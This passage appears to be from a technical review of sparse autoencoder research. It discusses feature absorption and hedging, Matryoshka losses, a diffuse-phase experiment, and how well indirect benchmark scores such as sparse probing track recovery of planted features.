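| Penalty | Two latents of value 1 | One latent of value √2 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| p-annealing at p = 0.2 | 2 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Number of active latents (JumpReLU) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties that reduce shrinkage therefore increase the reward for absorption relative to the penalty for one latent. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, but absorption frees a place for another active latent, which can reduce the error. This comparison covers only the incentives, not the results of training. JumpReLU's penalty acts only on the thresholds in its original form, and p-annealing did at least as well as L1 on chess and Othello despite the larger reward for absorption. Chanin and colleagues found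 absorption in every trained language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the width or L0 at best reduced absorption without eliminating it.

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka loss, which trains the early groups of latents to reconstruct well by themselves. However, each early group is in effect a very narrow autoencoder, so Matryoshka training reduces absorption but causes hedging.

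Hedging adds a positive component of B to the encoder of A's latent, and absorption adds a negative one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel out by giving the early groups' losses a smaller weight. They planted one general feature and three specific ones, each active 15% of the time the general feature fired. With a weight of 0.25 on the early loss, the autoencoder learned nearly perfect latents. A much larger weight led to hedging, and a weight of zero led to absorption.

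They then gave the three specific features rates of 2%, 20% and 50%. No single weight worked for all of them. At the best compromise, a weight of 0.17, the general latent still hedged towards the most common specific feature and had a slight gap for the rarest.

On Gemma 2 2B, setting each group's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger group gave better results on several indirect measures than either the ordinary Matryoshka loss or no Matryoshka loss. One measure of how well latents separate concepts improved with larger weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Rebalancing the weights seems to help only partly, and separate weights for individual latents might work better.

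The simplest precaution against a wrong L0 is to start with a high value and lower it. JumpReLU may also help, because its L0 isn't fixed in advance. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. This experiment used a training method from Anthropic instead of the original one, so other versions of JumpReLU may not do the same. A fair comparison seems to require forcing JumpReLU to a chosen L0, which removes this advantage. Below the right L0, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly on Gemma 2 2B.

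Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK but expect it to behave like BatchTopK. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK on independent features is a reason to test that expectation. None of these experiments covers gated or p-annealed autoencoders.

### An experiment with neither recovery nor blending

All these calculations describe which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find that dictionary. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using a protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. Theory in that agenda shows that the best dictionary for two nested features has one latent for the general feature and one for the blend, as in the absorption example.

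The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, one feature could fire only when the other did. Plascencia trained 20 autoencoders from different starting points in each of ten settings, for 200 in total. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. A latent counted as a merge if it was very close to a weighted sum of two features and had a cosine of at most 0.9 with each.

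None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. They reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, explaining well over 99% of the variance. But the median feature's best cosine similarity averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 across the settings, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

Doubling the length of training in the best setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 autoencoders, trained in small batches as is usual in practice, covered all 165 settings in the protocol and also produced no recoveries or merges. However, a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features.

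The experiment used only plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, without an auxiliary loss or resampling, and all the runs used the same set of feature directions. It therefore provides little evidence about TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated, p-annealed or Matryoshka autoencoders. Plascencia lists tests of other designs as a next step.

It is also a weak test of absorption. Autoencoders failed just as badly when none of the pairs were nested, so nesting can't be what prevented recovery. Merging a nested pair would also have gained little, because the nested feature fired in only 3% of its partner's firings and 0.1% of all samples. In the toy model from *A is for Absorption*, these figures were 20% and 5%. Nesting a pair also made one of its features 32 times rarer, so the test can't separate the effect of nesting from that of frequency.

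The autoencoders' activations were also far less sparse than the true features. Roughly 75 to 120 latents fired per sample in a 64-dimensional space, when only four to eight features were active.

A rough estimate suggests that the penalty was too weak to prevent this. With the correct dictionary and an encoder that projects the input onto each feature's direction, interference would change each active latent's value by about 0.5. For eight active features, this gives a reconstruction loss of very roughly 1. Even at the largest penalty weight, 0.01, the penalty on the correct latents would be only about 0.12. A dense solution can avoid nearly all of the reconstruction loss while increasing the penalty only slightly, so the objective itself probably favoured it.

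Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recovered planted features with penalty weights of 0.03 to 0.3, above the range in this experiment, although the two losses may not have the same scale. A stronger penalty might not have helped here, because the median cosine peaked at a weight of 0.003 and was lower at 0.01.

Plascencia notes that the theory assumes each input gets the best possible latent values, while a real autoencoder has to compute its latent values with a simple encoder. The trained autoencoders may therefore have reached a good solution to their own objective without resembling the theoretical optimum.

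The blending mechanisms also can't explain the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found with independent features. In those tests, the width and L0 matched the data, and there was little to gain from blending features. Like Plascencia's autoencoders, the ones that failed mostly learned directions that weren't close to any single feature.

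## Can scores computed without known features stand in for recovery?

Scores computed without known features can stand in for recovery only to a limited extent. On data with planted features, sparse probing, a common score, follows recovery fairly well across a mixed group of autoencoders, but it often can't separate similar designs. Two other scores can rank good autoencoders below bad ones.

Researchers who study language models have to rely on such indirect scores. Karvonen and colleagues released *SAEBench* with eight evaluations. They chose not to combine the results into a single number because the best autoencoder varied from task to task.

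### Testing the scores on planted data

Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench* and *SynthSAEBench*, used the second to audit the first. The audit compares three of the scores with true recovery:

- **Sparse probing** selects the k latents that best distinguish inputs with a concept from inputs without it, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** trains a classifier for each of several related classes, switches off the N latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others do.
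- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender, switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

The audit used 35 trained autoencoders, covering the five architectures of the original *SynthSAEBench* comparison at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Chanin added three deliberately damaged autoencoders and an oracle whose latents exactly match the directions and firings of the 4,096 most frequent features. The oracle has an MCC and an F1 of 1, so it should rank first on any valid score.

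The concepts for sparse probing were either single planted features or combinations of two or three. The combinations imitate concepts such as "the letter L", which a language model might represent as two features, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the 35 trained autoencoders matched their rankings by MCC and F1. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. All rows use features frequent enough for an autoencoder of this width to represent.

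| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
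| Spurious correlation removal | N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Targeted probe perturbation had no relation to MCC at its usual setting of N = 10, and it tended to give lower scores to autoencoders with higher F1. It tracked MCC better when the test used rare features that the autoencoders had no room for, which suggests it responds to mixing between features.

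Spurious correlation removal ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders even at N = 10, where the metric looks acceptable. This may be because the oracle needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so switching off nine more removes other information. The problem would be much worse at N = 500, which might explain why the correlation becomes negative there.

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the planted data, in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strengths. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These values are rough because each variant had only five trained autoencoders. Still, a score whose correlation with MCC varies this much with the data is hard to trust on a language model.

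### How far to trust sparse probing

Sparse probing did best, but a correlation of 0.87 across all 35 autoencoders doesn't show that it can rank architectures with similar MCCs. Two of the five architectures, ReLU with L1 and matching pursuit, had much lower MCCs than the rest in the original comparison. If their 14 autoencoders also had the lowest MCCs here, a score that separated them from the other 21 but ordered each group at random would have a correlation of about 0.72 on average. The autoencoders also differed in L0. Researchers compare architectures at a fixed L0, but Chanin doesn't report correlations at a fixed L0.

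Accuracy also gets close to its maximum while recovery is still imperfect. With k = 16 and single features, almost every trained autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier with 16 latents can combine several imperfect matches for a feature, so no single latent has to match it well.

Another weakness is that sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, not the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public Gemma Scope autoencoder among its latents, probing accuracy changed by no more than 0.001. MCC is computed only from the decoder directions, so the two scores can agree only because training usually improves the encoder and decoder together. They could disagree for a design that improved one without the other.

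Sparse probing followed F1 less closely than it followed MCC. The classifier learns its own cutoff for each latent, so it can ignore weak false activations that reduce F1. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily for ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and matching pursuit, and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka. MCC rose gently or levelled off, and stayed above 0.55 for all five. Chanin shows these curves only as plots, but they suggest that tuning L0 by probing accuracy could give a value too high for reliable detection.

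The audit doesn't give a correlation between explained variance and MCC, but we can calculate one from the averages that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published for the same five architectures. The correlation is 0 at an L0 of 25 and 0.1 at an L0 of 20, so at a fixed L0, explained variance was almost useless for ranking the whole group by MCC. With only five architectures, moving one of them in either ranking can change these values a lot.

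### Noise and small differences

A score that tracks recovery on average can still be too noisy to compare two autoencoders. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

For the original version of sparse probing with one latent, two autoencoders' scores have to differ by at least 0.035 to be told apart. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and reduces this threshold to 0.004. For targeted probe perturbation with N = 50, the required difference is 0.083, while the autoencoder's average score was only 0.094.

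Chanin also tracked the scores while training BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. With N = 500, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell during training. Taken at face value, this would mean training made the autoencoders worse.

A second experiment compared four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many groups of latents the loss used at each step. Chanin trained each variant from three starting points and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those were basic measures such as squared error and explained variance. On another nine scores, a different variant did best for each starting point.

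Ranking the variants by squared error gave the same order every time, with the variant that used one sampled group first. The variant with two groups always had the best sae-probes score with five latents. A repeatable score may therefore still rank the variants incorrectly, and we can't tell from this experiment which of the two recovered more features.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Another way to test an indirect score is to give it an autoencoder that can't have learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues did this on Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 latents and three kinds of restriction:

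- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder train normally.

They also measured causal editing. This test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table shows their results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

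| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen autoencoder also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. For this score, one language model describes a latent from examples of text that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, so good scores don't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

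That conclusion is reasonable, but "match" overstates the results. The abstract reports the best baseline result for each score, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did much worse on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with k = 1 and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They had higher explained variance in all 30.

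The baselines are also only partly random, because frozen-decoder autoencoders still learn when each latent should fire. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on those firings, so they can't detect a random decoder. In Chanin's audit, shuffling the decoder left both scores unchanged, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

The frozen encoder is the more informative test for these two scores, and freezing it does change them. Probing accuracy with k = 1 fell from 0.72 to 0.64 (guessing would give 0.50), and only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

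The soft-frozen decoder leaves a lot of room for learning, because a latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by almost 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that latent as far as possible towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a latent almost certainly can't reach 0.8, but it can still represent much of the feature. The soft-frozen results are therefore better evidence that SAEs can score well with imprecise directions than that they can do so with random ones.

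The scores could still be used to compare architectures, since a good autoencoder can score higher than a poor one even when both score high. However, the fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders at this layer differed by less than 0.02 on probing with k = 1, less than the variation between runs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new architecture and reporting the gap on each score. Running the baselines on planted data as well would show how those gaps relate to actual recovery.

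### One direction can dominate explained variance

Another problem with explained variance in language models is that an autoencoder can get a high score by reconstructing a single direction well. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often at only a few token positions.

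If w is the direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The usual score, based on total variance, understated the remaining error by a factor of about 890.

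This shouldn't change which of two architectures scores higher if both are trained on the same activations and reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, because their errors shrink by the same factor. But it can make the difference between their scores very small. On those Qwen activations, explaining 80% of the remaining variance instead of 67% would raise the total only from 99.96% to 99.98%. Comparing explained variance between models or layers is riskier, because w may differ.

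The effect depends heavily on how researchers prepare the activations. For the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders, the unexplained share of variance is typically only 2% to 5% larger outside the dominant direction than overall. For Qwen Scope it is about 99 times as large, but removing activations with extreme lengths reduces this to about 1.03 times. Planted data are much less affected. By my reading of the *SynthSAEBench* settings, even its most frequent feature contributes only about 1% of the variance.

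Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error on the remaining variance in every model they tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

Their study also shows a problem with another indirect score, agreement between autoencoders trained from different starting points. They selected the 50 latents whose removal most increased the language model's loss and counted how many had a close match in another run. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 97% had a match for ReLU with L1, compared with 6% for TopK and about a third for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The L1 penalty favours latents that point along the dominant direction, while TopK can build that direction from many different combinations of latents. ReLU with L1 therefore looks best on this score, although it had the lowest MCC of the five architectures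 on the standard *SynthSAEBench* data.

### Do planted data and language models give the same ranking?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on *SynthSAEBench* transfer to language models, and list five patterns that appear in both. Three of them concern the ranking of architectures:

- Matryoshka autoencoders do well on *SAEBench* despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on *SAEBench*.
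- BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal and among the best designs.

The other two are that latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes, and that L0 controls a trade-off between precision and recall.

The agreement is encouraging, especially for matching pursuit, where the planted data also suggest a reason for the poor scores. But the evidence is limited, because a random ordering of Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matching pursuit would put Matryoshka first and matching pursuit last one time in twelve.

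On language models, the comparison relies on the same scores that are being tested. *SAEBench* includes targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, so an advantage that came mainly from those two would mean little. A more convincing comparison would use the sae-probes score, at equal L0 and with several training runs per architecture.

The ranking on planted data isn't settled either. Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka last on *SynthSAEBench*, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that ReLU with L1 had the best MCC when firing strengths varied widely. The benchmark contains trees of features partly because earlier work showed that autoencoders for language models have trouble with hierarchies, so some of the agreement may come from building that difficulty into the data.

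If researchers adjusted the planted data until its ranking matched the one the indirect scores give on language models, any errors in those scores would carry over into the test meant to check them.
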